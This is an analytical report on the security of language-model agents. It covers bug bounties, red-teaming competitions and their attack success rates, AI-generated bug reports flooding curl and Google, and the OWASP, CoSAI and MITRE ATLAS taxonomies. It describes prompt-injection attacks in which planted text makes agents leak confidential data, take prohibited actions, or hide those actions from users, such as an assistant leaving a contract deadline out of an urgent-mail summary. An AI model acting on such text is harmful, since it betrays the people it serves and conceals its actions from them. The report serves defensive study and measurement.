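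He criticises paying per bypass because a company can reward one finding after another and mark each as closed without changing the design that produced them. Google responded differently to the research on Gemini CLI, its command-line coding agent, which had failed to enforce a restriction the operator had set. Google gave the flaw the maximum CVSS score of 10.0 and described the remedy as an update to its trust model, which suggests that it saw a problem with the design. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a job could leave behind material that the next stage treated as trustworthy.

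Meged builds automated attack agents for a living, so he has a commercial reason to stress flaws that ordinary checks miss. But Anthropic's payments and Google's advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real. A bounty programme could address his objection by paying extra when a researcher shows that several bypasses have one cause. This would also give researchers a reason to report the cause before they had reported every bypass separately.

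### The agent competition of 2025

Individual cases show that a flaw existed but give little idea of how often an attack would work or whether another company's model would have resisted it. Organised competitions are better suited to those questions because everyone attacks the same tasks under the same rules.

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a large competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. The organisers released 44 scenarios in four weekly waves. Each scenario had simulated tools and a rule that contestants had to make the agent break. In one, they had to trick an assistant with access to medical records into opening another patient's file. Contestants could attack as the user, by typing to the agent, or plant text in material that the agent would read. Automated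 judges scored the results, and contestants could appeal to human experts. The prizes totalled $171,800 and were awarded for speed and for being first to break a model, as well as for the number of successes.

Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, which is one success in 29 attempts, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the organisers' paper, gives a success rate of 12.7%. The two figures differ because the paper divides successes by user sessions, and a contestant could make many attempts in one session. The paper also breaks the session rate down:

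| What the agent did | Attacker typed to it as the user | Attacker planted text | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Adopted a forbidden objective | 7.0% | Not tested | 7.0% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Planted text worked nearly five times as often overall, and nearly nine times as often at getting an agent to do something forbidden. The two methods were not always tested on the same scenarios, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The gap still supports the decision of several bounty programmes to pay for reports of hijacked agents but not of ordinary jailbreaks.

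Contestants broke every model at least once on every behaviour they tried with it. The organisers found little connection between a model's size or general ability and its resistance to attack. OpenAI's o3 was added after contestants had spent weeks improving their attacks, so its rate probably makes it look weaker than it would have if it had been included from the start.

### Attacks that the user does not notice

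Gray Swan's next large agent competition tested only attacks that used planted text. To succeed, an attack now also had to make the agent give the user a reply that did not reveal the harmful action it had carried out. For example, text planted in a marketing email might get an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary of urgent mail. The user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline.

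*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition in which 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate in the earlier competition was 3.4%, but the newer one set different tasks and made success harder, so the similar rates don't show that models had failed to improve.

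Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Although few attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, contestants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, or 35%. Both figures matter to a company deciding whether to let an agent handle its payments, because a determined attacker will look for a scenario that works.

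The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attack on a strong model is therefore worth reporting to other developers too, but they may have little interest in attacks on weak models. The 44 attacks are a small sample, and some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the model they had beaten.

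### Thousands of successes from a few tricks

The number of successful attacks can be much higher than the number of flaws. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies, but they counted an attack as new if a contestant had changed a few words. They found 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A company running a bounty might have treated these as one report and 62 duplicates.

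Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH measured a similar effect with two automated attack tools. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11. The test was small, but the copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of the four setups, probably because the tools kept rewording the same few tricks and the model learned to resist little else.

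The way prizes are awarded affects how often entrants repeat the same attack. At the 2025 DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, Gray Swan ran a small side contest with four prizes of $250 for the attacks that the judges found most interesting, so nobody could win by repeating one trick. The conference's AI Village has also held public exercises in attacking models, called the Generative Red Team challenges, the third of which took place that year. Dziemian and colleagues write that these challenges and Gray Swan's contests have together produced millions of attacks by people.

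This work is cheap for the organisers. The 2025 competition paid about $2.77 per success, compared with the $250 minimum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a security engineer who earned $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges, or less than $10 each. A competition success is worth much less to a developer than a new vulnerability in a live product, but Gray Swan also uses the attacks it collects to train two products, an automated attacker named Shade and a filter named Cygnal. Developers then hire the company to test new models with Shade, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) documents one such case.

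### Newer models and fixed tests

The rates from 2025 are out of date for the best models. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results from a newer benchmark. A single attempt to hijack Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

If the 15 attempts on Sol had been independent, a 3.1% chance on each would have given the attacker a 38% chance overall:

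1 − 0.969¹⁵ ≈ 0.38

The measured 20% is much lower, which suggests that the failures cluster in certain scenarios. If so, some tasks are considerably riskier than the average implies, and others are safer.

According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. It replaced the one built from the 2025 competition because Claude models had almost stopped failing the old one. Anthropic helped develop the new benchmark and published these results, in which its own models do best, so an independent replication would be useful.

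The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests must keep changing because real attackers adapt to each target and its defences. Fixed sets of attacks are more limited than competitions in this respect, because a model can learn to resist every attack in the set and still fail against a new one. Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions, and in October 2026 it announced its largest challenge so far, with $300,000 in prizes, according to its *Latest News*.

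### What a competition can and cannot measure

Bug bounty reports cannot show how often attacks succeed, because researchers seldom report failed attempts. A company that receives three reports of hijacked agents cannot tell whether they took ten attempts or ten thousand. A competition records every attempt, so its organisers can calculate a success rate. They can also spread attackers fairly evenly across models. In the contest on hidden attacks, most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, who did not know which model they were attacking. Bounties do not allow this kind of comparison, because researchers choose products based on the reward, the rules and what they already know.

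These controlled conditions made the competitions less realistic. Neither competition involved real accounts, customers or private data. In the contest on hidden attacks, contestants saw the whole conversation before writing the planted text and knew which action they had to cause. A criminal would usually have to guess both. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the classifiers and filters that normally protect their models.

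Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. The help that contestants received supports that description, but better attackers can still exceed those rates. OpenAI rebuilt the contest to test its automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios it tried against GPT-5.1, while people had succeeded in only a small share of them.

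A contest of this kind would also have missed much of what made EchoLeak and Meged's findings serious. The EchoLeak attack had to get past a classifier and a link filter, and the contest's organisers had switched such defences off. Meged's attack depended on how Anthropic's real harness approved commands and published their output, which simulated tools do not reproduce. Competitions are good at comparing models, but a company still needs people to attack its finished product.

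A live assistant that withstands many attacks can still be vulnerable. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an assistant had failed. He thought training had made such attacks much harder, but he still advised against using agents where a successful prompt injection could do irreversible damage. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about one in 2,000, and only for attackers no more skilled than those who took part.

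### What is missing from the public record

Bounty records contain few jailbreaks, false answers or offensive replies, since most programmes do not pay for them. Some rejected or neglected reports become public only because the finder writes about them. Piao and colleagues recall that academics once told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could mislead their language software. The academics received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

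Duplicates are a less obvious loss. Suppose two groups of researchers examine the same product without comparing notes. One finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The second group has found half of the first group's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws there are, which puts the total near 60:

40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

The groups have found 50 different flaws between them, and about ten remain. If they had found only four flaws in common, the estimated total would be 300, with 66 found and 234 remaining. The lists of accepted flaws would look similar, with 50 entries and 66, so only the number of duplicates would show that the second product is in far worse condition.

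The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, but both groups will notice the easy ones, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate. The method also requires a way to decide when two flaws are the same, which is difficult for attacks written in natural language. Still, a company that published its duplicate counts would give outsiders a better idea of how many flaws remain than one that published only its rewards.

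Confidential findings probably leave the largest gap. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, published 95 of their successful attacks, choosing ones that had worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. This was responsible, but anyone who studies the public set sees the attacks that matter least to users of the leading products. The developers received the attacks on their own models, and the British and American government institutes received the full data.

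Which cases become public also depends on who gains from publishing them. EchoLeak and the coding-agent flaws were both reported by security companies, which win customers by publishing striking discoveries. A student who finds a modest leak and receives a $500 bounty has less reason to write about it, and may have agreed to keep it confidential.

Developers also differ in how much they publish about their own tests. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that accompanied models in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for prompt injection in four settings, including browsers and coding tools, while OpenAI gave a single score for one setting and Google gave none for its Gemini 3 models. A count of published failures would be highest for Anthropic, even though attackers had the lowest success rates against its models in Gray Swan's contest on hidden attacks.

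## What AI-written reports do to bounty programmes

Writing a bug report used to take hours or days, which discouraged people from sending in guesses. A language model can write a convincing one in minutes, but whoever receives it still has to check whether it is true.

If checking a report takes *h* hours and a share *p* of reports is valid, finding each valid report takes *h*/*p* hours. At one hour a report, a fall in *p* from 20% to 5% raises that time from 5 hours to 20. The work can also become unmanageable if more reports arrive while *p* stays the same. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the free data transfer tool and library curl, quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in labour, about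 400 times the price of the scan.

The formula assumes that false reports take as long to check as true ones. Staff can reject crude false reports faster, but Stenberg complained as early as January 2024 that well-written ones took longer to investigate and discard.

### curl ends its bounty

In January 2026, curl received seven reports within sixteen hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, and the year's total had already reached twenty, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026). Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of the month to remove the incentive to submit slop, the maintainers' term for careless machine-written text. In a notice reproduced in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems.

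Some AI-assisted reports were useful even then. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a Swedish trade paper as reporting that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections.

The project left HackerOne for GitHub, a code-hosting site, in February, but returned in March because GitHub was not good enough for handling reports. It still paid nothing for reports. By April the AI slop had practically gone, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI flood. But reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop* puts the average gap between them at 50 hours in 2025 and one day by April.

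Stenberg says assessing a report takes hours to days, and better reports take longer. With 15.5% of reports confirmed, even one hour per report would mean about 6.5 hours for each confirmed vulnerability. The share of valid reports recovered, but the number of reports and the time needed to assess each one both rose.

Stenberg credits the decline in slop mainly to better tools rather than the end of the bounty, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, and maintainers of many other projects noticed the same change. curl stopped paying just as the models improved, so its experience doesn't show how much each contributed. It does show that people will search curl for flaws without being paid. They may not do the same for obscure software, since a security company can advertise a flaw it found in curl, as AISLE (2026) did with six.

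### Google, the Internet Bug Bounty and Intel

In March 2026 Google's bounty for open-source software began to require stronger proof for some categories, such as a reproduction in Google's own automated testing service, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products, though it still accepts reports about attacks on the software supply chain. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google as saying that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid. Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The pause was awkward for Google, which had spent much of the year praising AI bug hunting, as Keverenge (2026) points out in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

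Google's complaint and Stenberg's claim that the slop has gone may both be right. About 85% of the reports curl received in April did not identify a vulnerability, so a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities could call the vast majority invalid even if many described real bugs. Google was also still offering money, which may have kept attracting people who send in guesses. Its statement gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the reports were made up and how many described real but trivial bugs.

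The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software, also paused new reports, and SecurityWeek attributes the pause to an influx of AI-assisted research. Intel suspended a bounty that had paid up to $100,000 per flaw. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program* (2026) reports that experts suspect AI reports were the reason. Intel has not confirmed this, so its suspension is weak evidence.

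### Why reviewers reject reports

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, studied 9,942 published HackerOne reports from 316 programmes. Reviewers had accepted 8,542 of the reports and rejected 1,400. The researchers asked language models to judge each report from its text. They also trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, on four-fifths of the reports and tested it on the rest.

On the test reports, GPT-5's verdicts matched the human reviewers' 82% of the time, compared with 86% for simply accepting every report. GPT-5 recognised 91% of the valid reports but only 28% of the invalid ones, while the trained model recognised 96% and 43%.

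The researchers then sorted the reasons for rejection in the most common category, information disclosure. Some reports concerned another company's software or a product outside the programme's scope. Others described intended behaviour or data that was already public, or had too little impact to need action. Many of these findings are accurate but have no security consequence, so a model that only checks whether a report makes technical sense will tend to accept them.

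Giving GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, with the reason for any rejection, raised its detection of invalid reports in this category from 29% to 86%. It still recognised 89% of the valid ones. If a project applied a filter with these rates to 100 reports, 15 of them valid, about 13 valid and 12 invalid reports would get through. If each report took an hour to review, the time spent per valid report would fall from 6.7 hours to 1.9, but the project would miss one or two real vulnerabilities.

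Savings would probably be smaller in live programmes. The study tested the method on only one category. Only 14% of its reports were invalid, because companies choose which reports to publish and keep most rejected ones private. Adding the company's scope page made the filter worse, possibly because such pages mostly list web addresses.

Zheng and colleagues also found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the one with the lower reputation did in 25%. This may be favouritism, but accepted reports raise a researcher's reputation, so reputation is partly a result of the outcomes it is supposed to explain. Two companies can also have good reasons to treat the same weakness differently. In the paper's example, a business-software company fixed a flaw that the Kubernetes project dismissed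 because it affected nothing sensitive.

### Real vulnerabilities in large numbers

By November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for the year. According to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*, the June release fixed 18, including one that had been in the code for 25 years. The previous record was 11, and people had found most of the 18 with AI tools. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 9 October 2026 reported that another 24 were waiting for a single release. Later that month, about ten new reports arrived each day. Even if each took only two hours to check, a small team that includes volunteers would have to spend 20 hours a day on them.

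Larger companies also fixed more flaws. Microsoft fixed 79 in its monthly update of March 2026 and 966 in September's, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). In his talk, Stenberg listed 271 vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox that spring, and 127 in Chrome, up from 30. These totals include flaws from every source, including companies' own scans, so they do not measure what bounty hunters contributed.

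Most of the new flaws in curl are minor. All 18 in the June release were low or medium severity, and one of the 24 in October was high severity. A scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code with Anthropic's Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability, and other AI tools found many more, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht bij komende release recordaantal door AI gevonden kwetsbaarheden*.

The clearest figures on quality come from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the team's verdicts:

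| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg adds that curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have counted a year earlier.

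At one hour per report, a project that wants to fix bugs spends 1.1 hours on this batch for each real problem, while a bounty programme that pays only for vulnerabilities spends nine hours for each one it can reward. Bounty programmes therefore get much less out of these tools than software maintainers do, even when nearly all their findings are real.

### Duplicates, prices and deadlines

When many people run similar tools on the same code, they find the same flaws. Elektroniktidningen reports that maintainers hear about the same flaw several days in a row. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, but the company still has to read every report closely enough to tell whether it matches another.

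The overlap between two groups' findings can be used to estimate how many flaws remain, but these duplicates make the estimate too low. If both groups use the same model, they will overlap heavily on the flaws it finds easily and both miss the rest. The product would then look nearly free of flaws when the model had only found most of the ones it could.

Google has cut its rewards for some flaws that AI makes easier to find. Some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of what they were, according to SecurityWeek (2026), although a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. In the same overhaul, Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) describes the changes as a shift towards flaws that are harder for AI to find. Google expected to pay out more in total than the previous year's record of $17.1 million, but researchers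 who relied on income from modest browser bugs are worse off.

Disclosure deadlines are also changing. Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed protects users only if others are unlikely to find it. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking software HAProxy, told Elektroniktidningen that such embargoes are "pointless for vulnerabilities found by widely available tools".

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can comment on the assessment or propose a fix. Over 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, and curl still keeps serious flaws private. The compromise is reasonable for a project that cannot keep up with its reports. It would be a poor model for a flaw that took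 an expert weeks to find, because an attacker would be unlikely to find the same flaw within a few days if it were kept private.

### The remedies and whom they shut out

Every filter keeps out some people who have found something real.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Required proof of concept | Invented flaws | Users who saw a real flaw but cannot repeat it |
| Disclosure of AI use | Very little, since most reporters use AI | Honest reporters, if reviewers mark them down |
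| Reputation limits | Bulk reports from new accounts | Newcomers |
| Refundable entry fee | Reports with little chance of success | People without spare money or a bank card |
| Automated triage | Reports that resemble past rejections | People with unusual findings or mostly video evidence |
| Bonus for quality | Nothing directly | Nobody, but it favours people with time to polish |
| Ending rewards | Reports written only for money | People who need the income |

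Requiring a proof of concept, a working demonstration of the flaw, is the best defence against invented flaws. Proofs of concept used to be difficult to produce, but Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that one now takes "just a prompt or two", so requiring one does little to limit reports of real but trivial flaws. Each of the 45 findings in Anthropic's batch came with material for reproducing it, but only five were vulnerabilities. A programme that wants fewer reports has to require a demonstration of harm to a user as well as of the bug.

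Rules requiring reporters to disclose AI use have probably come too late to help. According to Stenberg, all of the hundreds of reports curl had received over the previous few months involved AI to some extent, so disclosure would no longer distinguish good reports from bad.

An entry fee makes careless reporting expensive. Suppose a programme pays $250 for a valid report and takes a $20 deposit, which it keeps if the report is invalid. Someone whose reports are valid 5% of the time loses an average of $6.50 per report, while someone with a 20% rate gains $34. A tool whose reports were valid 11% of the time, the rate in Anthropic's batch, would still earn about $10 per report, so the fee would deter guessing but not mass scanning. People who only wanted to help would also have to pay it.

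Limits based on reputation are easy to run, but they add to any advantage established researchers already have with reviewers. Shaming people is a harsher way to use reputation. Stenberg has publicly ridiculed people who sent curl worthless reports, and ITPro describes one who said his professional life had been "ruined". The threat of ridicule may deter a nervous beginner with a real finding more than someone using a throwaway account.

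A quality bonus gives good researchers a reason to write clearly, but it does not penalise people who send bad reports. Ending rewards removes the incentive to send a report just in case it pays. When curl ended its rewards, the number of reports did not stay down for long, so a project that closes its bounty still needs people to read reports.

Sponsors could instead pay for the reading of reports, without excluding anyone from submitting them. In March 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million to open-source security initiatives, partly to deal with low-quality AI-written reports, according to ITPro. Automating the repairs looks less promising for now. In a test by 1Password researchers, about half of AI-written patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw, according to TechRadar.

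### Evidence from LLM vendors

Most of this evidence comes from open-source software, which anyone can download and scan in bulk. Someone testing ChatGPT cannot read its code and has to use an account that OpenAI can limit or suspend. These restrictions should reduce the number of real but trivial findings, but inventing a report about ChatGPT is as easy as inventing one about curl.

A reporter can fabricate a conversation with a chatbot, but the vendor may be able to look for it in its own logs. The maintainers of curl cannot do this because curl runs on other people's computers. But flaws that appear only occasionally require repeated tests, which can make *h* much higher.

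The vendors' actions suggest that they are under less strain than curl. Google's pause did not cover its AI programme, and the company encouraged researchers to try its other bounties. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November, but Clubic notes that the company did not explicitly present the change as a response to AI-generated reports. OpenAI may have wanted better reports, more reports or both.

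Nobody outside these companies can calculate *p* for them. HackerOne's figure of a 222% rise in valid reports of AI vulnerabilities excludes invalid reports, which might have risen faster or slower.

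## Working groups that write shared lists and guidance

A bounty report describes a flaw in one company's product, and the company may never publish it. Yet many reports describe the same few mistakes. EchoLeak and the coding-agent flaws affected different companies, but in each case a stranger's text reached an assistant that could also read secrets and send them out. A working group gives a recurring mistake a common name, ranks or categorises it alongside other risks, and recommends controls, which are measures that prevent an attack or limit its damage. Companies that have never run a bounty programme can use this guidance for free.

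### The OWASP GenAI Security Project

OWASP's project began in 2023 with a list of the ten most serious risks in LLM applications, and has since added guides, training material and a second list covering agents. OWASP (2026) counts more than 30,000 members on LinkedIn, so the figure mostly measures interest. Hundreds of people contributed to the latest LLM list.

OWASP's *Becoming a Project Contributor* explains that anyone can contribute without joining OWASP or signing an agreement. Volunteers ask for access to OWASP's Slack workspace, pick a group and offer their help to its leader. Most groups write a document in four short rounds of work. OWASP publishes the results under open licences and credits significant contributors.

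Companies fund the project through sponsorship. The security firms F5 and WitnessAI became gold sponsors in September 2026, and CyberRisk Alliance's conference biography *Scott Clinton* credits the project's co-chair with attracting 140 sponsors. Anyone who proposes new work must include a version that needs no funding.

OWASP's *Project Governance* sets out how a proposal becomes official. A member posts it on Slack or submits an edit, then waits at least 72 hours. If nobody objects in that time, the group adopts it. OWASP calls this lazy consensus. If people can't agree, the dispute goes to the group's leader, then to a core management team and finally to the board. Larger efforts, such as a new list, need a written plan. The core team reviews it, normally for no more than four weeks, and then votes on it with the board.

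Anyone can join the discussion, but only group leaders, the core team and the board have binding votes. The board and core team elect new board members. Newcomers can therefore gain influence only by winning over the people who already have it, which rewards hard work but makes the leadership slow to change.

The latest LLM list came out in August 2026 and the agent list in December 2025. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post by a security vendor, explains that the LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agent list covers a model that acts through tools and remembers earlier sessions. A company with an assistant that reads mail and books travel needs both. An appendix to the LLM list matches its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which lists safeguards, and NIST's guidance for organisations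 on managing AI risk.

OWASP says people downloaded the new LLM list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours. When it released the agent list, OWASP (2025) said that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft had referred to its earlier guidance on threats to agents or built it into their products. The project also runs FinBot, a simulated financial application that people can practise attacking.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

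The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is a more corporate body. Google spent about a year assembling it, according to the company's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. It launched in July 2024 under the standards organisation OASIS Open, with members including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A year later it had more than 45 partner organisations, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary with New Principles* (2025).

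Sponsors fund CoSAI, but any developer can take part in the technical work without paying. Contributors join scheduled meetings or work in a group's public GitHub repository. A governing board and a technical steering committee oversee the project. The four people who chair these bodies, listed on CoSAI's GitHub page, work for Google, Cisco, IBM and Anthropic.

CoSAI's working groups cover the software supply chain, preparation for AI-assisted attacks, risk governance and secure design for agents. The founding charter, CoSAI (2024), included only the first three. CoSAI also publishes a Risk Map for identifying and reducing security risks in AI systems. According to *CoSAI*, an unofficial online summary, a January 2026 paper on the protocol that connects models to tools lists nearly 40 threats in 12 categories.

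It is hard to tell how many companies use this material. The coalition's most popular GitHub repository, which belongs to the agent group, had 120 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. But large companies could follow the guidance without starring the repository, and CoSAI's members could apply it to products that millions of people use.

### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE sorts the attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve) and technique (how the attacker does it). Each technique has an identifying code, so an analyst at one bank can label an attack and an analyst at another can find the same entry. The catalogue also includes mitigations and case studies. It does not rank any of its entries.

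Members of the public can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies, and MITRE publishes updates every month. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes new tools that should make proposals easier to submit. The tools came from Secure AI, a project in which members of a MITRE research centre help to expand the catalogue. Its 16 contributors include Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, along with five banks and a hospital company, which mostly need to defend AI systems and have less to gain from selling protection.

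MITRE grades each technique in ATLAS by the evidence that it works. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a feasible technique has worked in research, a demonstrated one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a realised one has been used in a real attack. Readers can filter the catalogue by these grades. MITRE's older and more general catalogue, ATT&CK, excludes anything that has worked only in a laboratory or a red-team exercise, according to its *Contribute* page. Defenders can therefore learn about attacks earlier from ATLAS, but it includes some that criminals may never use.

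Security teams can also use the catalogue to simulate attacks. Secure AI has written guidance and code for this, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's own chatbot.

### Prompt injection in three vocabularies

OWASP has the broadest definition of prompt injection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the 2026 edition of its list defines the term as any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. The results can include biased or harmful content as well as leaked data. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, as it has in every edition.

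MITRE's definition of prompt injection centres on an adversary and has three forms. In the *Direct* form, the attacker types the prompt himself, including to get harmful content. The *Indirect* form uses text planted in a source the model reads, such as a website. The *Triggered* form uses instructions that take effect after some action or event on the victim's side, often in an agent. MITRE files prompt injection under the tactic "Execution", according to PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data.

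CoSAI's charter names prompt injection as an example of a security risk but does not define or rank it. The charter excludes misinformation, bias, abusive content, and the generation of malware or phishing messages from the coalition's scope, so an attack can be in scope even when the harm it causes is not.

These differences affect how people would classify the same event:

| Event | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | CoSAI's charter |
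|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes an assistant leak private mail | Prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | In scope |
| A user talks a chatbot into writing abuse | Prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | The abuse is out of scope |
| Planted text waits until the victim opens a file | Prompt injection | Triggered prompt injection | In scope |
| An employer's hidden instruction in a job advert affects an honest applicant's AI-written letter | Unintentional prompt injection | No adversary, so no clear match | No malicious input, so no clear match |

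The job advert comes from OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, the entry in the previous edition. The second row is more likely to cause problems in practice. A researcher who reports a jailbreak as "direct prompt injection" is using MITRE's term correctly, but most bounty programmes would reject the report. Someone comparing two companies' prompt injection figures would also need to know which definition each company used.

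The groups also emphasise different defences, though their approaches are similar. OWASP advises companies to assume that attackers will eventually get the model to obey them, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go. Willison's "lethal trifecta" leads to much the same advice. CoSAI concentrates on designing agents that are secure from the start.

MITRE's mitigations include logging what goes into and out of an AI system, so that staff can spot an attack or investigate it later. Logging would not have caught Meged's last attack on Anthropic's coding agent, which left nothing in the logs. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, does not yet contain the information needed to match defences to prompt injection. Of the three groups' advice, OWASP's is the most useful to someone designing a product, because following it reduces the damage even from attacks that nobody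 notices.

### What the rankings rest on

OWASP ranked earlier editions by judgement alone. For 2026 it also collected 7,714 incidents and used classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter:

score = 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents

The vote and the incident record often produced different rankings. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that someone relies on, ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record.

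OWASP cannot have applied the weights to simple rankings. Prompt injection was at best eleventh by incidents, so its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both put it second, its average rank would be 2, and it would have taken first place. OWASP probably combined scores instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score of 1 from the vote and 0 from incidents would give prompt injection 0.75, just ahead of a risk that scored 0.7 on both. First place would then depend on the size of prompt injection's lead in the vote.

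OWASP says that few successful prompt injection attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them, which it calls a defence effect. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the ranking hard to disprove, since OWASP could treat either a high or a low number of incidents as a sign that the risk is serious. The competitions are better evidence for a high ranking, because attackers broke every model in the 2025 contest even though few of their attempts succeeded.

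Independent figures suggest another explanation. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 GitHub security advisories that referred to LLM components. From those about software that is built for LLMs or often supports them, two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 using OWASP's 2025 categories. They could give an advisory more than one label, and they agreed well before settling their differences (Cohen's kappa of 0.76). The table compares OWASP's rankings with the number of advisories in each category.

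| Risk | OWASP rank, 2025 | OWASP rank, 2026 | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| Excessive agency (too much power to act) | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing or money) | 10 | 6 | 17 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | 0 |
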